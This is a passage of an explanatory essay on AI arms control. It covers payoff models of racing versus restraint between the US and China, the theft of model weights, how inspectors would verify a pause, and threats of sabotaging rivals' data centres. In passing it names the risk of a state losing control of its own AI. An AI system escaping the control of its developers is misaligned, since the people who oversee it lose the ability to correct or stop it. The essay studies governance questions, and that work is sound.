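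Another difference makes theft less useful to a follower. Once the Soviet Union had enough bombs to deter an attack, its four-year delay in getting them hardly mattered. Shulman and Armstrong argue that a state only a few months behind in an intelligence explosion could be many technological generations behind, and that this gap might let the leader safely disarm nuclear-armed rivals. They also think the leader could keep its monopoly with far less expense and far fewer deaths than the United States would have faced in keeping its own after 1949. Their argument assumes that better software quickly leads to better weapons, which is doubtful wherever someone has to build factories first. But if that assumption is even partly true, a theft that leaves the thief six months behind might not restore the balance, whereas the Soviet theft helped to do so.

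Opponents of AI regulation have argued that competition between countries would defeat any attempt to slow AI, as it had defeated efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) responded to this argument. Shulman and Armstrong later argued that states have more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find an agreement harder to verify and enforce. A state that breaks a nuclear treaty can be punished afterwards, but one that secretly completes an intelligence explosion might be strong enough to ignore the punishment.

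### How much trust an agreement needs

Katzke and Futerman describe the choice between racing and restraint as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers restraint as long as the other holds back too. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If q is the chance that the other state holds back, restraint is the better choice when

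10q > 2q + 1 × (1 − q)

This is true whenever q is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. The threshold is this low because Katzke and Futerman assume that even the winner of a race does badly, through war, loss of control of its AI or the collapse of its own democracy. Anything that makes a lead more valuable makes an agreement harder to keep. If winning alone were worth 8 instead of 2, each state would need to be at least 33 percent sure of the other, and at 9.5 it would need to be 67 percent sure. Above 10, no amount of trust would be enough.

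Protecting the weights makes restraint easier. In another of their examples, the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build it, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it builds. But if China's chance were that high only because it could steal American weights, and would otherwise be 5 percent, good security alone would make restraint the better choice.

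A second model, by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, lets two firms slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of the fastest possible pace of AI development, and any AI that gets ahead of it creates a risk of disaster. Suppose racing together would raise both firms' profits by n a year. If the risk is a constant h a year, keeping pace with safety is worth more to both firms than racing when

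h > (1 − g) × n

If n is 30 percent and g is one half, the risk has to be above about 15 percent a year. Even then, each firm may be tempted to cheat, and more so the longer it can hide its newest model, because it can build a bigger lead before the other responds. A stolen model running in secret would be an extreme case.

### Inspectors and spies

Barnett writes that to enforce a pause, governments would need to ban training runs above a certain size, move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that makes training more efficient. Other states would need to check that they had done so.

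A model that can already do AI research would undermine much of this system. No government could prove that it had deleted every copy, and a small unmonitored cluster could run one. At present, people would notice if the few researchers able to advance the frontier disappeared into a secret programme, but a programme could use the model in their place without drawing that attention. Barnett therefore considers it far easier to prevent the training of such models than to contain them afterwards.

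Inspections also create openings for spies. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) describes how the information states need to check each other's compliance can also give a rival a military advantage. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspectors could distinguish a test from an earthquake when seismologists couldn't, but they could also use their visits to spy.

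Inspectors checking an AI agreement would have to see more than a test site. While confirming that a data centre isn't doing forbidden research, they may learn how the company does its permitted research, and an insight can be short enough to remember. As a last resort, Barnett suggests switching the chips off and letting inspectors confirm that they have no power. This reveals almost nothing, but it also prevents the owner from using the chips for permitted work.

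Some American analysts think China would cheat on any agreement. An article from the National Institute for Public Policy argues that China wants AI arms control because it is behind in AI and expects only the United States to comply. It compares this to Germany's conduct under the Treaty of Versailles. But China would have similar reason to doubt that American companies had deleted their best models.

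### Would a pause survive a theft?

The United States and China have not agreed to a pause. In September 2026, according to Axios, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. After the presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, without giving details. IFP recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying them. The incident channel could be useful if a criminal group stole a model from either country, since both governments would want to stop the group, but neither government is likely to use it to admit a theft of its own.

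According to Fudenberg and Koh, a plan that the AI Futures Project published in 2026 outlines how the threat of sabotaging or destroying a rival's data centres might sustain cooperation between the two countries. Such a threat could deter a large secret training run, which needs many chips in places that a rival can find. It would be less effective against a stolen model running on a small hidden cluster.

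How much that matters depends on the number of hidden chips. Suppose the leader would have a multiplier of 10 if it ran its best model on all its chips. By Greenblatt's formula, a cheat with the same model and 5 percent as many chips would have a multiplier of 0.5, so in a year-long pause it would make six months of ordinary progress while everyone else stood still. That is a real but not overwhelming advantage, although the formula may not hold for so few chips.

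In November 2026 Dario Amodei proposed an American law, rather than a treaty, under which companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause, so research with older models would continue.

A thief would not wait before using a stolen model. Suppose the leader keeps using its old model for 90 days, which speeds up its research fivefold, while a thief copies the new model on the first day and could use it to speed up research tenfold. Over the 90 days, the leader makes 15 months of ordinary progress. A thief with as many chips as the leader makes 30 months of progress, but one with 40 percent as many makes only 12 and falls further behind despite having the better model. In this example, the thief gains ground only if it has more than half the leader's chips.

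By that measure, the wait would probably survive a theft by China, which has far less AI computing power than the United States. A complete halt would be much more fragile, because the leader would make no progress while the thief with 40 percent of its chips would gain a full year in three months.
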